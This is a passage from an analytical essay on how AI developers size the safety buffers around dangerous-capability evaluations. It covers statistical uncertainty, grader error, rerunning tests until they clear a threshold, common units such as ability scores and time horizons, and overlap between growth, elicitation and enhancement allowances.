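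Whether the choice of tasks belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on the measurand, the quantity being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to split the variance and estimate the difficulty of each question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well an AI model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. Some pairs of AI models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

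A developer worried about hackers needs the generalized figure, because real attacks will target machines other than the 50 in the test. It also has to find out how the variance on its own test splits between runs and tasks. In NIST's data, which cover 22 models on three benchmarks, several models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent from run to run, but the table questions differed more from each other. Extra runs would therefore reduce the noise more on the fallacies, and extra questions would help more on the tables.

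### A budget for one score

Grading adds another source of error. Suppose an automatic grader passes a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures. If the observed pass rate is *q*, the corrected success rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With *q* = 20%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, the corrected rate is 17.6%. An error of one point in *f* changes the result by 0.97 points, while the same error in *s* changes it by only 0.21, because most runs are failures. People checking the grader should therefore focus on how often it passes failed runs.

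The table gives a full budget for this test. The error rates, the size of the last entry and the even split between the first two rows are invented. A developer could estimate the actual split only by running each task at least twice. All figures except the sensitivities are in percentage points.

| Source | Evidence | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Type A: 50 independent tasks | 4.0 | 1.18 | 4.7 |
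| Variation between runs | Type A: one run of each | 4.0 | 1.18 | 4.7 |
| Grader passes failures | Type A: 100 failures checked by hand | 2.2 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Grader rejects successes | Type A: 50 successes checked by hand | 4.2 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| Faulty or leaked tasks | Type B: within 3 points either way | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Combined | | | | 7.2 |

The last source is a Type B entry because the testers know only a range. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 3/√3 = 1.7 points. The one-sided 95% allowance for the whole budget is 11.9 points, and the upper limit is about 30%. The limit is nearly the same as before because the grading correction lowered the score while the added sources widened the allowance. Running each task four times would cut the combined uncertainty from 7.2 points to 6.0, while doubling the number of hand checks would cut it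 only to 7.1.

Broken tasks can make a model look weaker than it is, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while tasks whose answers were in the training data can make it look stronger. In July 2026, NIST began a program that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the data secret addresses leaks, but someone still has to find broken tasks by reading the records of failed runs.

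*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers every row of the table. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends running each task several times, comparing automatic graders with human ones on a representative sample, and scanning transcripts for cheating. The guidance gives no typical error rates, so each developer has to measure its own.

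### Errors that more tasks don't reduce

An uncertainty budget with invented numbers can make grading look like a minor source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes closest to a real uncertainty budget for AI tests. In one case, Messing found that grading was the largest source of variance. Messing took 141 responses from four models to prompts about hate speech, self-harm and other hazards. Three AI graders judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The experiment took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

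Disagreement between graders about particular responses made up 44% of the variance, or 87% under an alternative statistical model, while the wording of the instructions made up about 4%. Under either model, a tester with one grader would miss much of the variance. Compared with the basic test, using three graders and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the basic test and reduced the error only slightly further.

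These results come from judging whether responses are safe, which is more subjective than checking whether an agent has broken into a computer. They are probably a better guide to tests of biological weapons advice, where a grader has to decide whether a long answer would help someone.

Messing also found that ordinary confidence intervals are often too narrow because they leave out the choice of grader and wording. On the safety test, 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time, and on a test that rated political ideology on a scale, they did so only 49% of the time. An allowance with 80% coverage fails four times as often as intended. Adding tasks makes the coverage worse because the calculated interval shrinks while the error from the grader stays the same.

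A developer can also exploit this variation. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer would instead be tempted to report the lowest score. If scores vary across reasonable choices of grader and wording with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of ten will be about 6 points below the average. Fixing these choices before the test or averaging all ten scores would prevent this.

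### Rerunning until the interval clears the threshold

Under METR's 2024 protocol, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the tester can keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below it. Until then, the model counts as above the threshold, so the developer has to pay for more runs or accept the stricter safeguards.

The tester has to correct for stopping early, because each new look at the data is another chance to get a lucky result. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold and every round uses fresh tasks. After one round, there is a 2.5% chance that the interval will lie entirely below the threshold. If the tester recalculates after every round and stops at the first favorable result, the chance rises to about 7% over five rounds and 10% over ten, and a tester who kept going indefinitely would eventually clear the model. Clinical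 researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial's results before it ends. One standard correction for five planned looks widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors on each side, which brings the overall chance back to 2.5%.

METR's rule reruns the same tasks, however, so extra runs can narrow the interval only so far. In the example with 50 tasks and a 20% success rate, the upper end of the 95% interval is 31.1% after one run of each task, 28.8% after four and 27.8% after an unlimited number. If the threshold is a score of 27%, the upper end will stay above it no matter how many runs are added. An evaluator who ignored the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would see the interval shrink around 20% and would soon clear the model, but the result would apply only to those 50 tasks.

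METR also preferred average success rates to a rule based on whether the model ever succeeds, as Anthropic's one-in-ten rule was. A single success is a much noisier result, and relying on it leaves more room for rerunning a test until it gives the desired result.

### The sources that don't fit

Benchmark noise suits the GUM's method because a tester can repeat the measurement while the model's weights stay the same. The elicitation shortfall is a bias that always has the same sign, and repeating the test with the same poor scaffold will give the same low score. To correct for it, a developer needs to estimate its size.

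A developer that believed better elicitation would add between 0 and 10 points could raise the score by 5 points and make a Type B entry with a standard uncertainty of 10/√12 = 2.9 points. This works only if nobody could add more than 10 points. Project Naptime raised a hacking score from 5% to 100%, and nobody looking at the original score would have known to enter a range of 95 points.

Metrologists usually find hidden biases by measuring something whose true value they already know. In an industrial version that Piano describes, a factory measures a reference part of known size with the same machine and procedure that it uses for its products, and the difference between the measured and known sizes shows the error. Password-locked models are the closest thing AI testers have to a reference part. But the factory's method works only if the reference part is similar enough to the product,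 and password-locked models may not be similar enough to the models being tested.

Growth between assessments is a change in capability, not a measurement error. Even a doctor's scale accurate to the gram can't show what a child will weigh next year. A measurement model could define next year's capability as today's capability plus growth, and the formula would combine the two uncertainties correctly, but the figure for growth would still have to come from a forecast. The same is true of post-release enhancement.

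The most fundamental difficulty is in the first step, defining the measurand. Unlike a success rate on 50 tasks, "the ability to significantly help someone make a biological weapon" is not a well-defined quantity. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) points out that AI capabilities overlap, change with context and can be observed only indirectly, through benchmarks and similar signs. Nobody has established what kind of scale they lie on, or whether it makes sense to add them.

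The kind of scale determines which calculations make sense. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer stages, which have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from stage I to stage II isn't the same as the step from III to IV, so an average stage has no clear meaning. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels seem to be on this kind of scale. A developer can say that Critical is worse than High, but not that a model is 0.3 of the way between them with a standard uncertainty of 0.1.

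To compare a measurement with a limit, such as the maximum concentration of mercury in industrial water, metrologists calculate the probability that the true value is within the limit. If the limit in the hacking example is a score of 30%, the corrected score of 17.6% and the combined uncertainty of 7.2 points give a probability of about 96%. But Bilson and colleagues note that the standard procedure leaves out any uncertainty about where the limit should be. If experts' uncertainty about the right score for the threshold had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is more than all the sources in the noise budget combined, the probability would fall to 84%.

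### The case for AI metrology

People who call for a metrology of AI accept most of these objections and treat them as a research program. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. Song and colleagues write that current AI tests often lack repeatability and precision, and may also reward skill at taking tests, predict real use poorly or fail to capture abstract concepts such as deception. They argue that better metrology would reduce "the need for large safety margins".

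Perrier responds to the problem of definition by turning to psychology, which has faced it for a century. Psychologists can't observe intelligence or personality directly, so they infer them from many test items and check whether the items fit together. Perrier would combine such methods with ordinary metrology, which suits measurable things like computing power, and with a mathematical theory of when numbers can represent a quality. Even a proof that some capability has no meaningful scale would be useful, because developers would know not to set numerical limits on it. NIST's statistical model is a step toward this approach because it estimates an underlying capability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

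Bilson and colleagues propose extending the GUM to categorical results by reporting a probability for each category. They tested the idea on satellite images of land and on heart rhythms. An AI developer could use it to report a 90% chance that a model is below "High", 9% that it is at "High" and 1% that it is at "Critical", without specifying the distance between the levels. To check such probabilities, the developer would still need a collection of models whose true danger is known, which nobody has.

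*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include several staff of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also treats metrology as the basis for combining random and systematic errors. It argues that benchmarks can't measure what happens when people use AI in practice, and calls for field tests and adversarial testing as well. Field tests would help connect a benchmark score with real danger, but a developer can't run a realistic field test of a biological weapon.

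The GUM's history offers some encouragement. In 1977, the world's highest authority on metrology asked for help because laboratories had no agreed way to express uncertainty. Almost all of the 21 laboratories that replied to a questionnaire wanted a common method, but they disagreed about which one. The organizations eventually settled on a method and published it as the GUM. But the laboratories already agreed on what a meter was. They also compared their results with each other, which AI testers rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

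Better measurement could shrink the noise allowance, and with good reference models perhaps the elicitation shortfall. It would do little for growth.

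## Is there a common unit in which the allowances can be combined?

A developer can't add even well-measured allowances until they are in the same unit, and the people who measure them mostly use different ones. For a single model, a developer might have six months of growth, an elicitation shortfall of 8 percentage points, post-release enhancement equivalent to 1.7 times the training compute, and a standard error of 5.7 points. The basic inequality requires all four as distances on one scale.

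A step on that scale has to mean the same gain in the relevant skill anywhere between the test result and the threshold. Otherwise an allowance measured on today's model will be the wrong size for a stronger one. The steps don't have to be equally dangerous, because a developer with one capability threshold only needs to know where the threshold is.

### Percentage points

Noise and the elicitation shortfall are usually measured in percentage points. A developer could measure growth in the same unit by comparing the scores of successive models, and enhancement by retesting an old model with new tools.

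Points don't work as a common unit near the ends of the scale. A model at 95% has no room to gain 8 points, and a model at 0% may be close to its first success or nowhere near it. Points on different tests aren't interchangeable either. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against a model's general ability, and some curves are much steeper than others, so the same small improvement in ability raises the score a lot on some benchmarks and by only a few points on others.

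### Fitting an ability score

These curves come from a method that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the way psychologists compare people who took different exams. Each model has an ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

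This logistic curve is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores because those provided too few links.

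The data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

Perrier classifies a score of this kind as a hypothetical interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, as with temperatures in Celsius. A developer could say that growth had used up half of its buffer, but not that a model was 80% of the way to being dangerous, because that percentage would change with the choice of zero.

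### What 8 points are worth

Solving the formula for ability gives

*C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α,

where *p* is the score. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 (an invented figure) and better elicitation adds 8 points. If the score rises from 46% to 54%, ability rises by 0.08. If it rises from 91% to 99%, ability rises by 0.57, about seven times as much.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how ability relates to training compute, time horizon and calendar time, which gives the same two gains in other units:

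| Unit | From 46% to 54% | From 91% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Training compute | 1.6× | 30× |
| Time horizon | 1.3× | 8.2× |
| Frontier progress | 1.7 months | 12.4 months |

A developer that recorded both gains as "8 points" would treat less than two months of progress as equal to a full year's.

But much of the difference depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve. On a straight line, an 8-point gain is worth the same anywhere between 0% and 100%, so we can't tell from the data whether the second gain is seven times the first or equal to it. The logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing tests on which its model scores around 50%.

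Tests for dangerous capabilities often produce scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with a different zero and unit. In its data, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 19%, and the two models were 3.15 index points apart. If the logistic curve is right and these two models are typical, an equal gain of 11 percentage points, from 50% to 61%, would take only about 1.4 index points.

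### Effective compute and Anthropic's two counts

Compute-equivalent gains are multiples of training compute, and a developer can convert a score into such a multiple if it knows how scores rise with compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the relation between ability and compute from three families of Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer therefore corresponded to 0.168 × ln 6, or 0.30 units of ability. The individual families gave rates from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the buffer between 0.22 and 0.36.

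The rate may also change as models grow. If a new training method helps large models more than small ones, a doubling of compute is worth more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no common unit. It called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic measured the methods in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and it called combining them into an overall metric "an ongoing area of research".

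Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data such as coding and science. This measure would leave out the gains from reinforcement learning, as pretraining loss does. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The calendar count covered post-training gains only crudely, because six months counted the same whether or not someone invented reasoning models in that time. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, six months of post-training improvements amount to a factor of 1.7, so the company would have retested after a much smaller gain from post-training than from pretraining.

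The policy also never combined the two counts. Suppose effective compute had risen 3.9-fold and 5.9 months had passed. Neither count would have reached its limit, but if the gains multiply, the total would be 3.9 × 3^(5.9/12), or about 6.7-fold, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still have ordered an assessment, but the rule didn't require one.

Anthropic has since started to use an ability score. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview places the model in the trend using an adapted version of Epoch AI's index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The public and internal data overlap so little that Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. A regulator couldn't apply a threshold set on one index to the other.

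A shared unit doesn't make growth easy to estimate, either. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card, reports that progress on Anthropic's index sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen for the change in pace.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is easier to understand than an ability of 2.65. To convert a shortfall, a developer can recalculate the horizon using the better agent's results, and it can treat noise the same way. For other quantities it can use the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted,

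time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58),

with the horizon in minutes. The formula gives GPT-5 about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimates of a little over 2 hours on its original tasks and 3.6 on its revised ones. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks did worse on the whole, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

Each doubling of training compute adds only about 0.62 doublings to the time horizon, the product of the two conversions (0.168 × 3.69). A sixfold buffer is therefore 2.6 doublings of compute but only 1.6 doublings of the horizon. Kinniment and colleagues measured the current trend as one doubling of the horizon every 3.6 months, a rate that would use up the buffer in just under six months. Without the conversion, the estimate would be more than nine months.

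How gains on this scale compare depends on whether one counts hours or doublings. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5. In hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling. Doublings seem more sensible, but they don't all add the same amount of danger. Going from 4 minutes to 8 probably makes no difference to an attacker, but going from completing most of an attack to completing all of it might make a big difference.

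Time horizons stop being a useful measure once models can do nearly all the longest tasks. They also suit some dangers better than others. The length of an attack on a computer network is naturally measured by the hours an expert would need, but it is less clear what length to assign to advice that helps a novice avoid a laboratory mistake.

### Months of frontier progress

Calendar months are probably the easiest unit for managers and regulators, because testing schedules already use them. To convert an allowance from another unit to months, the developer divides the gain in ability by the yearly rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that rate at 0.55 units a year for the best models, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the old sixfold buffer was equal to about 6.6 months.

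However, the amount of progress made in a month changes over time. In the same data, ability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, so the same buffer equalled ten months of progress at the earlier rate and about five at the later one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports an even larger acceleration at OpenAI, whose loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

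That doesn't mean danger is growing seven times as fast. Loss would also make a poor common unit. According to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's article, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. Still, "six months of progress" is a bad unit for an allowance that has to stay valid for years. A developer can convert the final buffer into months when explaining it, as long as it states the rate it used.

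### Adding the four allowances

The ability score is the most convenient of these units for adding the allowances, because Ho and colleagues provide conversions to the others. The table converts an invented case based on the earlier hacking test, with a score of 20% on 50 tasks, again assuming a slope of 4.

| Allowance | Original figure | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between assessments | 6 months | 0.28 |
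| Elicitation shortfall | 8 points (20% to 28%) | 0.11 |
| Post-release enhancement | 1.7× compute | 0.09 |
| Benchmark noise | 9.3 points (20% to 29.3%) | 0.13 |
| Total | | about 0.6 |

The total is equivalent to a factor of about 9 in time horizon or 36 in training compute, so a company could make the same buffer sound larger by stating it in compute.

The assumed slope affects the total more than the uncertain conversion from compute does. If the slope were 2 instead of 4, the shortfall and noise allowances would double and the total would be 0.84. Using the lowest or highest of the three Llama rates would change the total by less than 0.03. A developer should therefore put more effort into measuring the slope of its own hacking test than into refining its estimate of how compute relates to general ability.

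### One dangerous skill

A general ability score could miss a model that becomes dangerous at one thing without improving much at anything else. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, tests hacking, and none tests whether a model can help make biological weapons. A full unit of ability is more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But if all the benchmarks counted equally, a model that gained a full unit in hacking alone would gain only about 0.03 overall, which is less than three weeks of ordinary progress.

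Models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Perrier suggests that a single scale of capability may not exist, since one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

The general score also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. A company could lower its models' scores by splitting the tests those models do badly on.

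One reply is that each capability threshold can have its own scale. Epoch AI already publishes separate indexes for software engineering and math alongside its general one, which now combines 41 benchmarks. To study Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a similar index and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, code that takes advantage of security flaws.

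A separate scale works best for hacking, where there are enough tests to combine. It is harder to build one for biological weapons, because Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests and laboratory trials are slow. A separate scale also needs its own conversion rates, because the rates of 0.168 for compute and 0.55 a year for growth describe general ability, and those for hacking may be quite different.

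### Checking a unit

A sound unit shouldn't change much when the tests behind it change. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, leaving out some of the benchmarks at random each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original estimate, but 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone could therefore make a growth allowance about 20% too small or too large.

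The unit should also predict results on tests that weren't used to fit the scale. A developer could leave out its own hacking test, predict each model's score on it from the other cybersecurity benchmarks, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. If the predictions are poor, distances on the scale are a poor guide to distance from the threshold.

A more demanding check is to compare systems that reached the same score in different ways. In the CAIS results, for example, GPT-5.4 nano with the better agent scored about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with the simpler agent. If gains from scaffolding and gains from training share a unit, the two systems should do about equally well on a new set of tasks. If the smaller model does much worse, the developer can't add an enhancement allowance to a growth allowance just because both are in units of ability.

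None of these checks shows where on the scale the danger begins. To find out, researchers would have to give groups of people models of different abilities and measure how much more each group could do, for example in a simulated network attack or a harmless laboratory task. If the trial used several models spaced evenly along the scale, it could also show whether equal steps in ability bring equal increases in what people can do.

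## Do the allowances overlap, and do they move together?

Even in a shared unit, adding the four allowances gives the right buffer only if each gain is counted in exactly one allowance and the sources are all large at the same time. The second condition is needed because a sum of worst cases leaves room for all of them at once.

### One gain counted three times

An AI agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A scaffold can get around this limit with compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. AISI used compaction in its hacking tests so that models could use 50 million tokens. Suppose compaction doubles a model's time horizon (an invented figure), and the developer tested the model without it.

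To set its allowances, the developer then has a second team retest the model with compaction. The team finds a gain of one doubling, which the developer counts as elicitation shortfall. Records of older models show that their users also gained a doubling when they adopted compaction after release, and the developer counts that as post-release enhancement. The growth trend includes the same doubling, because it compares last year's model without compaction to this year's model with it. If the developer adds the three allowances, it reserves three doublings, or a factor of eight, for a gain that is only a factor of two.

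The overlap comes from mixing up two dates. A tool that existed on the day of the test, but that users adopted three months later, looks like both a shortfall and an enhancement. Sorting gains by when someone invented the technique, and by whether the model itself has changed, removes the overlap:

- The shortfall covers techniques that people knew on the day of the test.
- The enhancement allowance covers techniques that people invent later and apply to the tested model.
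- The growth allowance covers changes in the model itself, through the developer's further training or a newer model.

An outsider's fine-tuning counts as a technique here, because the outsider starts from the tested model.

In symbols, let *C*(*M*, *K*) be the logarithm of the most that anyone could get out of model *M* with techniques *K*, at a price that attackers can afford. *M*₀ is the tested model and *M*₁ the next one. *K*₀ is what people know on the day of the test, and *K*₁ is what they know at the end of the period. Then

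*s* = *C*(*M*₀, *K*₀) − *m*

*e* = *C*(*M*₀, *K*₁) − *C*(*M*₀, *K*₀)

*g* = *C*(*M*₁, *K*₁) − *C*(*M*₀, *K*₁).

When the developer adds these to the test result *m*, everything cancels except *C*(*M*₁, *K*₁), the capability that has to stay below the threshold. For a decision about releasing the tested model, the developer leaves out *g*, and the sum is *C*(*M*₀, *K*₁). Benchmark noise is counted separately, as the random error in *m*.

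Compaction now has one place in each situation:

| Situation | Where the gain belongs |
|---|---|
| The testers use compaction | In the test result, with no allowance |
| Compaction exists, but the testers leave it out | Elicitation shortfall |
| Someone invents compaction after the test and adds it to the tested model | Post-release enhancement |
| The developer trains the next model to write better summaries of its own work | Growth |

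### What the boundaries leave out

The definition of *K*₀ has to specify whose knowledge counts. If *K*₀ contains only what the developer's testers know, a scaffold that an intelligence service has built in secret counts as a later invention. But the service can use it on the first day, when a developer that retests every few months has reserved little for enhancement. If *K*₀ contains what anyone knows, the secret scaffold counts toward the shortfall, though a retest by the developer's second team won't reveal it. The wider definition is safer because the shortfall allowance must be fully in place from the first day.

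The allowances must also leave no gap in time. If a company tests a model on 1 March, releases it on 1 May and starts counting enhancement at the release, no allowance covers enhancements invented in March and April. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, those two months amount to a factor of 1.2. The enhancement period should begin on the day of the test.

New combinations of old techniques are harder to classify. Big Sleep's code browser and debugger, for example, were not new kinds of tool. Goemans and colleagues write that many breakthroughs come from combining several kinds of gain, such as when a hacking agent uses a scaffold to recognize weaknesses and a large computing budget to test many attacks. A workable rule might be to call a combination known if the second team could have assembled it in the time allowed for a retest, and an invention otherwise.

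The boundary between the model and its surroundings causes a different problem, because some gains need both a new model and a new scaffold. Here is an invented example in time horizons:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| New model | 4 hours | 16 hours |

The full gain is a factor of 16, or four doublings. A developer that tests the new scaffold on the old model finds one doubling. If it also measures growth with the old scaffold, it finds two more and predicts 8 hours instead of 16. If it measures both gains in the most favorable setting, it finds two doublings from the scaffold and three from the model, and predicts 32 hours. Measuring enhancement on the old model and growth with the new scaffold, as the formulas do, avoids both errors and gives 1 + 3 = 4 doublings. This convention counts the whole joint gain as growth, but a developer could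 just as well count it as enhancement, provided it did so every time.

Joint gains of this kind may already exist. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside its own scaffold, Claude Code, while adapting Claude Code to Claude. Claude models did exceptionally well with that scaffold on CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in their data, but they can't tell whether joint training was the reason. If it was, a developer that tests its new model only with a general-purpose scaffold will miss part of the growth.

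A gain can also move from the scaffold into the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study, examined when a "student" model can learn to match a "teacher" that works inside a scaffold. Students of the same size as the teacher stayed behind it, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. Once a developer has trained a scaffold's benefit into its next model, putting that model back into the scaffold may add little. Adding the old scaffold gain to the new model's score would then count it twice.

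### Tools inside the growth trend

The most serious overlap is probably between growth and enhancement, since developers are likely to take growth from a public trend. That trend compares models from different years, each tested with the scaffolds of its own year. It therefore approximates *C*(*M*₁, *K*₁) − *C*(*M*₀, *K*₀), which is growth and enhancement together.

METR's trend includes at least some improvement in scaffolds. METR originally developed one of its two main scaffolds, Triframe, for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Before each action, Triframe has several copies of the model propose steps and others rate them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest.

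A critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that much of the recent change in practical ability came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR's trend leaves out because METR tests models in its own scaffolds. But when METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. The missing gain seems to be about zero on these tasks, but it could be larger in ordinary use, where a person often checks and corrects the agent's work.

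Whether the trend already includes enhancement makes a moderate difference over a single testing interval. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, expected growth over 7.5 months is 2.1 doublings. Enhancement equivalent to tripling training compute each year amounts to 0.6 doublings of time horizon over the same period, using the conversion from Epoch AI's data. The total is therefore 2.1 doublings (a factor of about 4) if the trend already includes all of that enhancement, and 2.7 doublings (a factor of about 6.5) if it includes none. A developer can settle this for its own models with one extra test whenever it tests a new model, by retesting the old model with the new scaffold. The result fills in the upper right cell of the table of time horizons above.

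### Three smaller overlaps

A margin may cover alternatives that can't both apply to the same copy of a model. In 2024, METR suggested a margin for enhancements that could come from the developer before its next evaluation or from malicious outsiders, particularly thieves. A developer that splits this margin may reserve too much if it sets aside the full amount for each, because the company and the thief work on separate copies. If new scaffolds add 1.5 doublings to the company's copy and 1.0 to the stolen one, the more dangerous copy has gained 1.5 doublings, not 2.5. The developer needs room for the larger gain, plus anything the thief could add by copying the company's methods.

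The definition of the threshold can also overlap with an allowance. Anthropic's 2023 threshold already counted capabilities that post-training could add for less than 1% of the training cost, so a full shortfall allowance below it would have counted much of the same improvement twice.

Developers can count noise twice because they estimate the other allowances from noisy scores. The interval around METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies a standard deviation of about 0.57 doublings for one score. The difference between two scores with independent errors of that size has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.57 = 0.8 doublings. If a developer finds that past growth varied with a standard deviation of one doubling, only √(1² − 0.8²) = 0.6 doublings of that would be real variation in growth, and the rest would be noise that already has its own allowance. The true figure is probably between 0.6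 and 1, because errors from the choice of tasks partly cancel when developers test both models on the same tasks.

### Why the sources might rise together

Allowances that don't overlap can still move together. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities vary together. A buffer depends on the correlation between surprises, meaning departures from what the developer expected. If a developer expects two doublings of growth and half a doubling of enhancement, it needs to know whether enhancement tends to exceed half a doubling when growth exceeds two.

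Reasoning models are an example of one invention raising every source: growth, the shortfall of any test that kept its old budget, and enhancement. Their arrival roughly coincided with the faster progress that Epoch AI found in 2024. The reinforcement learning behind them also made extra computing during use more valuable, so old testing budgets became too small. According to Goemans and colleagues, reasoning models didn't appear earlier partly because giving earlier models more computing didn't help much. AISI reports that larger budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests until recently, but that models from around November 2025 can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Anyone holding the weights of an older open model could also try to add reasoning training to it.

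Stronger models may also gain more from the same tools. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to help less as models improve, because the models can manage without them. They expect the opposite for complex systems, in which a model works through many steps with access to many tools.

AISI's hacking results give a rough size for one such link. The trend AISI found was about 60% steeper with its larger token budget than with the small one, so each doubling measured at the small budget comes with about 0.6 doublings of extra shortfall. If growth turns out one doubling higher than expected, the next model's shortfall will be about 0.6 doublings higher too.

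The correlation depends on this slope and on how much growth and the shortfall each vary. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of one doubling, and the shortfall also varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. The shortfall's total standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and its correlation with growth is 0.6. If the unrelated variation were 2 doublings, the correlation would fall to 0.29. Both values for the unrelated variation are invented, and AISI's 60% comes from one set of tasks and a small number of leading models.

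Faster research would link the sources in a similar way. AI systems that help companies invent training methods can probably also help them invent scaffolds, and Gundlach and colleagues mention automated scaffold design as a possible source of rapid improvement.

### Why they might offset each other

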